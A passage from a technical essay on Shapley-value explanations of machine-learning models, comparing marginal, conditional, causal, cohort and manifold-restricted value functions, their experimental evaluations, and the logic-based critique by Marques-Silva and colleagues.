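Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case whose value on each feature occurs nowhere else in the data, which is common with precise measurements. Keeping only the rows that match it on a given feature leaves just the case itself, so every nonempty coalition is worth f(x). The first feature to join then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders of joining gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. They note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would make all ten scores identical. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal. An analyst can also model how the features depend on one another, but this is demanding because every coalition needs its own conditional distribution.

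### The case for marginal averages

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal function with a causal argument. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x), which means that someone sets X to x rather than observing that it has that value. The distinction matters because pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause rain, even though a falling barometer predicts it. Similarly, cases in which x₁ happens to equal 1 may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences would distort a measurement of x₁'s effect.

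The argument has four steps. The contribution of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input. The inputs of a program are the numbers in its fields, which are distinct from the properties of the person whom they describe. Typing a new number into one field leaves the other fields alone, however the properties are related in the world. Therefore, after someone sets the fields in S, the remaining fields keep their usual joint distribution:

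E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal function. The calculation requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that a program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right quantity all along, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately. SHAP's developers accepted the point, at least for trees, and the documentation of SHAP's tree explainer cites the paper.

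On this view, running the model on an impossible input is a legitimate experiment. Nobody can have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but anyone can enter those values and see what g returns. The argument is sound for questions about the program, but its second step sets aside the outside world, which many people who ask for an explanation also want to know about. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common misinterpretation to read marginal SHAP scores as evidence of real statistical or causal relationships. According to the paper, a doctor may use the scores to decide whether to trust a diagnosis model, but not to learn how a patient's age relates to heart disease.

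Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position by placing axioms on the model f instead of the game v. One axiom, demand monotonicity, requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's score must not fall when its value rises. The conditional value function can violate this. Suppose the points (x, y) = (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely and the model is 100x + y. Feature y scores about 16 at (1,0), because y = 0 implies x = 1, but about −8 at (1,1). Raising y therefore increases the prediction but lowers y's score. With the marginal value function, y scores −2/3 at (1,0) and 1/3 at (1,1), so its score rises with its value.

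They propose a simpler value function, Baseline Shapley, which compares the case with a single reference case x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).

They show that, under some technical conditions, this is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry, demand monotonicity and invariance to units of measurement, and gives no credit to idle features. The proof turns explanation into a cost-sharing problem. It shifts and flips the feature scales so that the baseline is zero and the case being explained has no negative values, then writes the model as the difference of two nondecreasing functions. An existing theorem determines how to share the cost for each function.

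The marginal function averages Baseline Shapley scores over randomly drawn baselines. For g at (1,1), the baseline (0,0) gives the scores (11, −10) and the baseline (1,1) gives (0, 0), which average to (5.5, −5). Baseline Shapley therefore uses the same impossible inputs as the marginal function.

The uniqueness of Baseline Shapley also depends on the choice of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show that replacing demand monotonicity with a proportionality axiom singles out another method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, the case (5,1) and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. The analyst must also pick the baseline, which can be useful. For example, to explain a refused loan in terms of what the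 applicant could change, the analyst can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, which makes the score for age zero.

### The case for conditional averages

Aas, Jullum and Løland were early advocates of conditional averages for dependent features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, summarise their argument that marginal scores can give an incorrect explanation when features are highly correlated. Frye and colleagues use conditional averages in their asymmetric values for a related reason, to base the explanation on inputs like those in the data.

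Advocates of the conditional function can also defend the credit it gives to features the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues connect this credit to redlining, in which lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods. A lender's model might use postcode but not race. If postcode predicts race and race is on the list of features, the conditional function gives race a nonzero score, while the marginal function gives it zero by construction. An auditor looking for proxies would want the conditional score, but it would mislead Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor, who wanted to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature, so no single score can serve both purposes.

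However, a conditional score alone does not identify a proxy. With f = x₁, both features score 0.25, so the scores do not show which one the model uses. An auditor would need the marginal scores or the model itself to find out.

Gnasso treats the marginal and conditional value functions as measures of different quantities and calls the choice between them unsettled. In his view, the conditional function is the right one for asking which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Outputs on impossible inputs are a measurement error for that question, but they belong in the measurement when the question is about setting the inputs.

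*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise argues that the choice between the two functions depends on the application. A programmer who wants to find out why g reacts so strongly to a faulty thermometer needs an explanation that is true to the model. A scientist who has fitted a model to learn about the thing it predicts usually wants an explanation that is true to the data, and would not want it to change with the arbitrary c in g.

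This settles many cases, but someone refused a loan may want to know both how the program used their application and which facts about their life made refusal likely. The impossibility argument above shows that no single set of scores can serve both aims, so the analyst has to report two sets or choose one aim.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues accept that an explanation should be about setting features but reject the separation between a program's fields and the world. Their causal Shapley values use

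v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

where the intervention changes the person or thing itself, and the change spreads to whatever those features cause. Raising someone's income may raise their savings, for example, while typing a higher income into a form does not. The formula looks like Janzing and colleagues' left-hand side, and only the meaning of the intervention differs.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although season affects temperature. Suppose an autumn day and a winter day are both 13°C. The marginal function explains both predictions identically and gives season no credit, even though 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The causal function gives season a share of the credit because changing the season changes the temperature.

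Unlike the conditional function, it also depends on the direction of cause and effect. If some feature caused temperature, observing the temperature would tell us about that feature, but setting the temperature would not affect it. In the two-feature example, the scores at (1,1) depend on why x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

| Value function | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
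| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | (0.25, 0.25) | (2.75, −2.25) |
| Causal, common cause | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |

Under f, the idle feature x₂ gets credit only if it causes x₁. Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from replacing a feature's value while the distribution of the other features stays fixed, and the indirect effect comes from the change in that distribution that the replacement causes. When x₂ causes x₁, its score of 0.25 is entirely indirect. Scores from the marginal function include only direct effects, so a root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets zero.

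The causal value function changes only v, so it keeps Shapley's formula and symmetry axiom, unlike asymmetric Shapley values, which restrict the order in which features join a coalition. Its main requirement is a causal graph, or at least part of one.

Causal Shapley values can still use impossible inputs, as the scores for g show. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 also makes x₂ equal 1, so the worth of {1} is 1. But setting x₂ to 1 does not affect x₁, so the impossible input (0,1) occurs half the time and the worth of {2} is −4.5. Any coalition that contains an effect without its cause can produce impossible inputs, as happened with Bob's failed check.

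Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In their example, x₁ partly causes x₂, and they argue that it is incoherent to force x₂ to its observed value without the value of x₁ that helped to produce it. They also criticize the conditional function for using effects to infer their causes, and the marginal function for missing indirect effects.

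Sun and colleagues' alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players, rather than the features. Arrows join the coalition one at a time, and a feature can have one arrow to the model and another to each feature it affects, so the method can pass a feature's observed value along one arrow before another. Sun and colleagues prove that DAG-SHAP is the only method with four properties they consider essential, including efficiency and credit for a feature's own influence, separate from that of its causes. It needs a complete causal graph without cycles. Even then, it can pass the observed x₁ to the model before passing it to x₂, so if x₂ always copies x₁, the model may again receive the impossible input (1,0).

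## Value functions built only from possible inputs, and how the choices compare in experiments

Causal graphs do not keep impossible inputs out of the calculation, and analysts seldom have a complete graph. Two other methods keep every coalition and exclude impossible inputs directly. Cohort Shapley averages predictions over real cases only. Manifold-restricted Shapley values start from hybrid inputs and discard those outside the region where the data lie.

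### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, begin with a similarity rule for each feature. The rule decides which cases count as similar to the one being explained, for instance those with the same sex or an age within five years. The cohort of a coalition S, written C_S, contains every case that is similar on all the features in S, whatever its other features. The worth of S is the average prediction over that cohort:

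v(S) = (1/|C_S|) · Σ_{i ∈ C_S} f(xᵢ).

The explained case is similar to itself, so no cohort is empty and every coalition has a worth.

Suppose a bank predicts credit limits from age and income, and one applicant's prediction is 320. The average prediction is 200 over all past applicants, 230 over those of similar age, 290 over those with similar income and 310 over the few who are similar on both. The score for age is then ½(230 − 200) + ½(310 − 290) = 25, and the score for income is ½(290 − 200) + ½(310 − 230) = 85.

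All four of Shapley's axioms hold for this game of cohort averages, but they apply less directly to the model. The scores above add up to 110, although the prediction exceeds the average by 120, because efficiency distributes the worth of the full coalition, which is the average prediction in the last cohort and can differ from f(x). A feature that the model does not use can also receive credit, as it can under the conditional function. If the rule requires exact matches, cohort Shapley is the conditional function computed on the table of observed cases.

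The analyst has to choose the similarity rule, and extreme choices make the scores useless. When measurements are precise, a very narrow rule gives every feature the same score, as exact matching did for the conditional function. A very wide rule puts everyone in every cohort, so all scores are zero. Mase and colleagues used a tenth of the feature's range for age and fare in data on Titanic passengers, but they generally leave the choice to subject experts. Averages over small cohorts may also be unreliable.

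One advantage of the method is that it needs only a list of predictions. In their later work on impossible data, Mase and colleagues had no access to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but could still apply the method to its predictions. They could score race, which the program does not take as an input, and also the errors in its predictions. They caution in the earlier paper that a high score for a protected feature does not prove discrimination.

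Excluding hybrid inputs can change which features rank as most important, as an example from the Boston housing data shows. The data describe 506 neighbourhoods by 13 features. Mase and colleagues picked one neighbourhood for which hybrid inputs would lie far from any real case, and compared cohort Shapley with Baseline Shapley, using the average of each feature as the reference. The model predicted a price of 28.38 for the neighbourhood, 13.43 for the reference, and 14.17 for one hybrid of the two in a region with no data. Crime was the most important feature under Baseline Shapley but among the least important under cohort Shapley. The share of land zoned for large lots scored zero under Baseline Shapley but had one of the highest scores under cohort Shapley, although the model hardly uses it.

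Mase and colleagues attribute the high score for crime to that one unreliable prediction, which is plausible, but they had no independent measure of how much crime mattered. They also created artificial cases by sampling each feature separately, and counted a case as realistic if some real case was similar to it on all features. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, about 13% of the artificial Boston cases passed, compared with over 90% of real cases held back for the test. For the Titanic data, 86% of the artificial cases passed, compared with between 90% and 96% of the real ones, so how often separate sampling produces unrealistic cases depends heavily on the data.

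### Interventions that stay near the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept the argument that an explanation should set features rather than observe them. They object only to the model's outputs in places where it has no data. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ],

where Z is a region that the analyst regards as possible. If the intervention changes only a program's fields, the calculation has three steps. The analyst forms hybrid inputs as for the marginal function, discards those outside Z, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. In practice a second model, trained to tell real inputs from artificial ones, often decides which to discard.

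Z can be the set of all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold ε, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. Both choices require a cutoff between possible and impossible inputs, which Mase and colleagues thought no one could draw reliably, and the scores can jump when the cutoff moves. For example, suppose two thermometers both read 0 in 45% of cases and both read 1 in another 45%, while each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. The model outputs the first reading, and the case to explain is (1,1).

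| Value function | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, mismatches allowed | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, mismatches excluded | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a threshold below 5%, every input is in Z and the scores match the marginal ones. Once the threshold reaches 5%, (1,1) is the only input in Z where the second thermometer reads 1, and the unused thermometer receives half the credit. The conditional function gives it less because it still includes the rare mismatches.

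ManifoldShap gives a complete game as long as some hybrid inputs fall inside Z for every coalition. Shapley's axioms then hold for v. Taufiq and colleagues also work out when the corresponding properties hold for the model, assuming interventions on a program's fields:

- The scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction within Z, which may differ from the overall average.
- The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, provided that Z stays the same.
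- Two features with equal values receive equal scores if the model, the data and Z all treat them symmetrically.
- An unused feature receives zero if Z is a box, with a separate permitted range for each feature, and the feature's own range excludes none of its values.

The last condition is severe because a box can exclude extreme values but not a combination of values that are each within range, such as a pregnant man. Taufiq and colleagues defend the credit that unused features receive in other regions. They consider a second model that equals f inside Z and outputs zero outside it. If the border of Z depends on a feature, so does this model, yet no possible input distinguishes it from f. They argue that a score of zero would therefore be misleading. This argument will not persuade someone who wants to know which fields the program reads.

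The restriction can define worths that an unrestricted intervention leaves undefined. For Bob, the loan applicant, it would discard every simulated applicant with good credit and a failed check, and average over the rest. It works less well for the earlier data in which x₃ = x₁x₂, because almost every hybrid input there is impossible. The analyst then has to widen Z until it includes some hybrid inputs that are only approximately possible.

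In exchange, the method protects the scores from changes to the model outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that among all ways of averaging the model's outputs with this protection, none uses a distribution closer to the original intervention. They contrast it with an earlier proposal by Yeh and colleagues (2022), which multiplies each output by the probability density of the input. That also reduces the influence of rare inputs, but it explains the product instead of the model. For two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), the density cancels the model's dependence on x₁, so x₁ scores zero even though f depends only on x₁.

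### Estimating conditional averages

The conditional value function does not need a region Z, but it needs a separate conditional distribution for every coalition. With ten features, that is 1,022 distributions, excluding the empty and full coalitions. Precise measurements seldom repeat often enough for an analyst to read these distributions directly from the data table.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed four ways to estimate the conditional distributions. The first assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The analyst estimates one set of means and covariances, and a standard formula gives the conditional distribution for every coalition. The second, a Gaussian copula, replaces each feature by its rank, converts the ranks to a normal scale, applies the same formula and converts back. It lets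 each feature have any distribution but still assumes that the features depend on each other as they would in a joint normal distribution.

Their third estimator makes no such assumption. It weights each training case by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the case's distance from x on the features in S, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then replaces the case's values for the features in S with those of x and runs the model. The inputs are still hybrids, although the heavily weighted ones combine similar cases. If σ is very large, all cases count equally and the result is Kernel SHAP's marginal average. Distances become less informative as S grows, so the fourth estimator uses the third for small coalitions and a normal distribution or copula for large ones.

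*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), by Frye and a different group of colleagues, develops two other methods, both using neural networks. The first trains a generative model to fill in absent features realistically. The second trains a network to predict f(x) from inputs with some features hidden, which estimates the value function without generating any inputs. In the paper's example of why splicing is a problem, keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from other digits produces images unlike any digit. Both methods depend on how good the trained network is. Mase and colleagues point out that a generative model can also produce cases that nobody has observed, and Taufiq and colleagues consider the network in the second method harder to train than the model it helps to explain.

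None of these methods indicates how uncertain its estimates are. Gnasso gives confidence intervals, but for a feature's importance across the whole population, not for its score in one prediction. The worth of a coalition is minus the average squared difference between the prediction and its conditional average. A feature's Shapley value in this game measures how much knowing the feature helps to predict the model's output.

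To estimate this, Gnasso fits the distribution of the features on part of the data and calculates scores on the rest, repeating until every part has been scored. Averaging a limited number of random draws exaggerates the squared difference, because the noise in the average is squared too. He removes this bias by splitting the draws into two independent halves and multiplying the difference from one half by the difference from the other. He computes the interval from the average score and its standard error.

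In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, between 91% and 96% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and Gnasso reports that more data did not help. Fitting a normal pattern of dependence to data with a different pattern also lowered coverage, to 80% and 88% for the affected pair. The intervals are least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between conditional and marginal functions matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

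### What the simulations counted as correct

An interval that contains the true conditional importance doesn't show that conditional importance is the right quantity to measure. Mase and colleagues argue that no "bakeoff" between algorithms could settle which definition of importance is right, because it would require known true attributions. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. Experimenters have still needed a standard, and they have chosen different ones.

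Aas and colleagues measured errors against the exact conditional Shapley values. In one experiment, the target was the sum of three normally distributed features plus a little noise, and every pair of features had the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.98. They fitted a linear model to 2,000 cases, explained 100 new predictions, and repeated this ten times. Kernel SHAP worked well for independent features, but all of their estimators had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The estimator that assumed normal features generally did best, as expected, since the features were normal.

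Much of Kernel SHAP's error in this test comes from the difference between the two value functions. Suppose the correlation between features is 0.5, the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, each feature averages 0 and the case is (1, 0, 0). The marginal scores are (1, 0, 0). The conditional scores are (13/9, −2/9, −2/9), because a value of 1 for the first feature raises the expected values of the others, and learning that they are 0 lowers the expected output. Even a perfect calculation of the marginal scores would therefore differ from the conditional scores by an average of 0.30 per feature. The experiment was meant to test how to estimate conditional values, and it gives good evidence on that, but it gives no evidence that they are preferable to marginal values.

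Taufiq and colleagues adopted the opposite standard, treating a model's interventional scores before any tampering as the correct answers. Their first test used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs x₁. They explained 500 predictions and counted how often each method ranked the unused x₂ above x₁. The interventional function never did, ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases, and the conditional function did in more than 30%. The last figure follows from the definitions, because the conditional function ranks x₂ above x₁ in this model whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.85·x₂, which happens in about 32% of cases.

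They then added 5x₂ to the model outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. The model's measured error stayed at zero, but the interventional function now ranked x₂ first in more than half of the cases. ManifoldShap ranked it first in about 10%, fewer than any other method compared. Its advantage over the conditional function again depends on assuming that x₂ should score zero.

Their second test repeated an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise hybrid inputs, then uses it to build a model that decides by race alone on real inputs and by two irrelevant columns on hybrid ones. Taufiq and colleagues made these columns correlate with race to test the conditional function as well. They explained 500 predictions in each of two data sets, one on 6,172 defendants in Florida and one on crime in American communities. The interventional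 and conditional functions both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

Here the standard is easier to accept, since the model uses race for every real person. But the test favours ManifoldShap in another way, because ManifoldShap was given the same region Z that determined when the attack switched behaviour. A real auditor would have to estimate the region without the attacker's classifier, and the misleading outputs could return for any hybrid input that the estimate and the classifier label differently.

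Extrapolation is a problem for other measures of importance too. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argued in 2021 that unrestricted shuffling forces a model to extrapolate, and that a measure of importance needs at least one more model. Gnasso cites their work to support the claim that this exaggerates the importance of correlated features. Cohort Shapley nearly avoids the need for a second model by using a similarity rule instead.

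In one debated simulation, two nearly identical features had no bearing on the target, but the fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and permutation importance was positive for both. Like the arbitrary 10(x₁ − x₂) in the earlier thermometer model, this term is almost zero on real data because the two features are nearly equal. Ewald and colleagues, who designed the simulation in 2024, counted the result as an error in the measure. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes it to the fitting procedure instead, since permutation importance would be zero for the true relationship. The disagreement is about whether the measure should describe the true relationship or the fitted model, which it describes accurately here.

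Gnasso judged each value function by its own standard instead of choosing one standard for both. In his simulation the model was 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂, which the model did not use, had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true importance of x₂ was 1.28 under the conditional function and 0 under the marginal one. As these values imply, the conditional intervals for x₂ excluded zero in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal intervals did so in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

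### Explanations in front of analysts

Another way to compare Shapley variants is to test whether their explanations help the people who receive them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight variants in 3,735 reviews of individual cases. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw a risk score, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short text based on them. They judged whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Some cases came without an explanation, for comparison.

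The table gives the results as odds ratios. The clarity ratios compare each explanation with the average one, so 1.52 means that the odds of a "clear" rating were 52% higher. The confidence and accuracy ratios compare reviews with an explanation to reviews without one.

| Variant | Source of absent values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | Each drawn separately from the data | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
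| Counterfactual | An altered case with a target output | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Conditional | Cases close to the observed values | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Marginal | All drawn together from the data | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Mean baseline | Feature averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Filtered conditional | Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
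| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Participants found the joint-marginal variant clearest, and it was the only one that scored significantly above average. This variant ignores even the dependence among absent features, so it is more likely than the ordinary marginal function to produce impossible inputs. However, participants saw only the resulting scores, so we cannot tell from their clarity ratings whether those scores were based on sensible predictions.

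Accuracy was measured against the recorded outcome of each case, and no variant improved it significantly. Several variants raised confidence, the conditional one most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without making better decisions. Common automatic tests of explanations did not predict the human ratings. Confidence was lower with explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features, which designers often assume are easier to use.

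The comparison is less reliable for the conditional and counterfactual variants. To produce scores within milliseconds, the researchers trained networks to approximate each method, then checked them against a slower Kernel SHAP calculation with the same value function. The networks identified the top feature 82% of the time for the joint-marginal variant, but only 63% for the conditional one and 53% for the counterfactual one. Some reactions to these two variants may therefore be reactions to a poor approximation. The researchers left out causal and manifold-restricted methods because they were too slow or needed strong assumptions, and cohort Shapley was not among the eight variants.

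## The logic-based argument that some sets of features should not count

A SHAP score averages changes in a model's output, however the absent features are filled in. Marques-Silva and Huang instead ask which feature values in a case are enough to guarantee the prediction. In a 2023 preprint, they compared the answers with exact Shapley values and found that the two often disagreed. Marques-Silva and Huang attributed the disagreement to coalitions that an explanation should not count. They published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2024.

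In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first set out to test the SHAP software by comparing its estimates with exact Shapley values, which recent algorithms can compute for decision trees and some related classifiers. The estimates and the exact values almost never ranked the features in the same order. Looking for another standard, Huang and Marques-Silva listed every minimal set of features that guarantees a prediction. The exact Shapley values disagreed with those lists too.

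### Sufficient and contrastive sets

A set of features is sufficient if every input that shares the case's values on those features gets the same prediction as the case. For a model that outputs a number, the analyst chooses how much the output can differ and still count as the same. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Each minimal sufficient set is a rule with no unnecessary conditions: if these features have these values, the model gives this output, whatever values the other features have.

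Suppose a model has three yes/no features, and feature 1 is a switch. When feature 1 is 1, the model copies feature 2, and when feature 1 is 0, it copies feature 3. For the case (1,1,1), the output is 1. The set {1,2} is sufficient, because the model copies feature 2, which is 1. The set {2,3} is also sufficient, because the output is 1 whichever feature the model copies. But {1,3} is not sufficient, because the model copies feature 2, which could be 0.

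A set of features is contrastive if changing only features in that set can change the prediction. For (1,1,1), the minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {1,3}, because the prediction can change if feature 2 changes alone or if feature 1 (the switch) and feature 3 change together.

A set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. Every sufficient set must therefore share a feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise the prediction could change while the values that guarantee it stayed fixed. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive set, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped. The same features therefore appear in the minimal sets of both kinds. In the example, the minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {1,3}, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}.

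A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. All three features are relevant for (1,1,1). For (1,0,1), where the output is 0, the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. This fits how the model works, since for this input it copies feature 2 and does not use feature 3. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, feature 3 has a Shapley value of 1/8, compared with −1/4 for feature 1 and −3/8 for feature 2.

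### The four-feature tree

An irrelevant feature gets the largest score in the preprint's main example, the four-feature decision tree described earlier. The tree outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0, as it does in the case to explain, (0,0,0,0).

Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone turns the output to 1, so {2}, {3} and {4} are the minimal contrastive sets. The only minimal sufficient set is {2,3,4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

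When all 16 inputs are equally likely, a coalition's worth depends only on whether it contains feature 1 and how many other features it contains.

| Number of features 2, 3 and 4 in the coalition | Worth without feature 1 | Worth with feature 1 | Marginal contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley's formula gives each row the same total weight, so feature 1 scores (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64, or 0.1719. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the average output, which is −3/16, so the other three features score −0.1198 each. Feature 1 therefore ranks first by absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

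Marginal and conditional averages give the same result here because the features are independent. None of the hybrid inputs are unrealistic, so excluding unrealistic ones would not change feature 1's score of 0.1719.

### How often scores and relevance disagree

To find out how unusual the tree is, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. They computed the scores and the relevant features for each function at all 16 inputs, then counted the functions with a mismatch at one or more inputs.

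| Mismatch | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with a score of the same sign | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% |

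These percentages can make the problem seem more common than it is, because a function counts even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 of the 1,048,544 combinations of a function and an input, or about one in 630. Marques-Silva and Huang recorded 105,184 occurrences of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one, so this happens in at most about a tenth of the combinations. The near-universal result in the first row is also less worrying than it looks, because a Shapley value is zero only if the feature never changes the average output or if its effects cancel exactly, and an irrelevant feature need not meet either condition.

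Few real classifiers resemble a randomly chosen function, but the mismatches are not limited to functions of four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved, by constructing examples, that each main kind of mismatch occurs in some function for every number of features above two or three. The proof does not establish how common the mismatches are among trained models.

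*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides some evidence on that from two decision trees in earlier publications. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. In a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened for 82 of 486. The paper also reports results for decision diagrams, which are similar to decision trees, built from five public data sets, where the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. These results are better evidence than the count over all functions, but the scores still weighted every combination of feature values equally, including combinations of symptoms that a clinic might never see.

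*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents an example in which the only relevant feature scores zero. The classifier has three features and four classes (0, 1, 4 and 7). The class is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and otherwise it is 0, 4 or 7. For the case (1,1,2), feature 1 alone is sufficient to determine the class, yet the scores are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Feature 1 lowers the average class value when it is added before feature 3 and raises it when it is added after, and these effects cancel exactly.

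The fault comes partly from averaging class labels as though they were quantities. If we rename class 4 as 2 and class 7 as 3, the scores become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, and feature 1 ranks first. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves say that the expected value is ill-defined when the classes are categories.

That explanation does not cover every case. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model whose output is a genuine number. The model outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 is 0. For the case (1,1), the average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known and 1.25 with feature 2 known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 when it joins first and subtracts 0.25 when it joins second, so its score is zero. Feature 2 scores 0.25, although it does not affect the output when feature 1 is 1. Létoffé and colleagues found similar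 results for continuous models, including ones with a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Testing the diagnosis

In the preprint, Marques-Silva and Huang blamed these mismatches on counting sets of features that should be disallowed in explanation, but they did not say which sets. They reasoned that the search for minimal sufficient sets considers only some sets of features, while Shapley's formula uses all of them.

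*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which they later wrote with Olivier Létoffé, instead attributes the problems solely to the value functions in use. If that is right, no coalition needs to be removed. But the original diagnosis is still worth testing, because the four-feature tree seems to support it.

The insufficient sets are the obvious ones to remove, because feature 1 gets all of its credit from joining them. The only sufficient set it can join is {2,3,4}, where it adds nothing. Suppose we admit only the sufficient sets and the empty set, which efficiency requires as a starting point. The admissible coalitions are then ∅, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}.

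As with inseparable features, no rule can satisfy all four axioms on this list, because single-feature steps cannot lead from ∅ to {2,3,4}. All four features are null under the restated axiom, but their scores must add up to −3/16.

The same difficulty arises whenever no single feature is sufficient, because the first step from ∅ must lead to a coalition of one. For yes/no functions of four features, only about 3% of function-input pairs have a feature that is sufficient by itself. In the journal article's three-feature example, feature 1 is sufficient by itself, and every joining order must start with it. Feature 1 therefore receives the whole difference of −5/12 between the prediction and the average, and the other features receive nothing. This is the desired answer, but removing insufficient sets gives no answer in the preprint's example.

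Excluding insufficient sets is also a problem in principle, because they are needed to show that a sufficient set is minimal. We know that {2,3,4} has no unnecessary member because none of {3,4}, {2,4} and {2,3} guarantees the output. Comparing {3,4} with {2,3,4}, for example, shows that feature 2 is needed. Marques-Silva and Huang's own table for the tree covers all 16 sets, including the insufficient ones.

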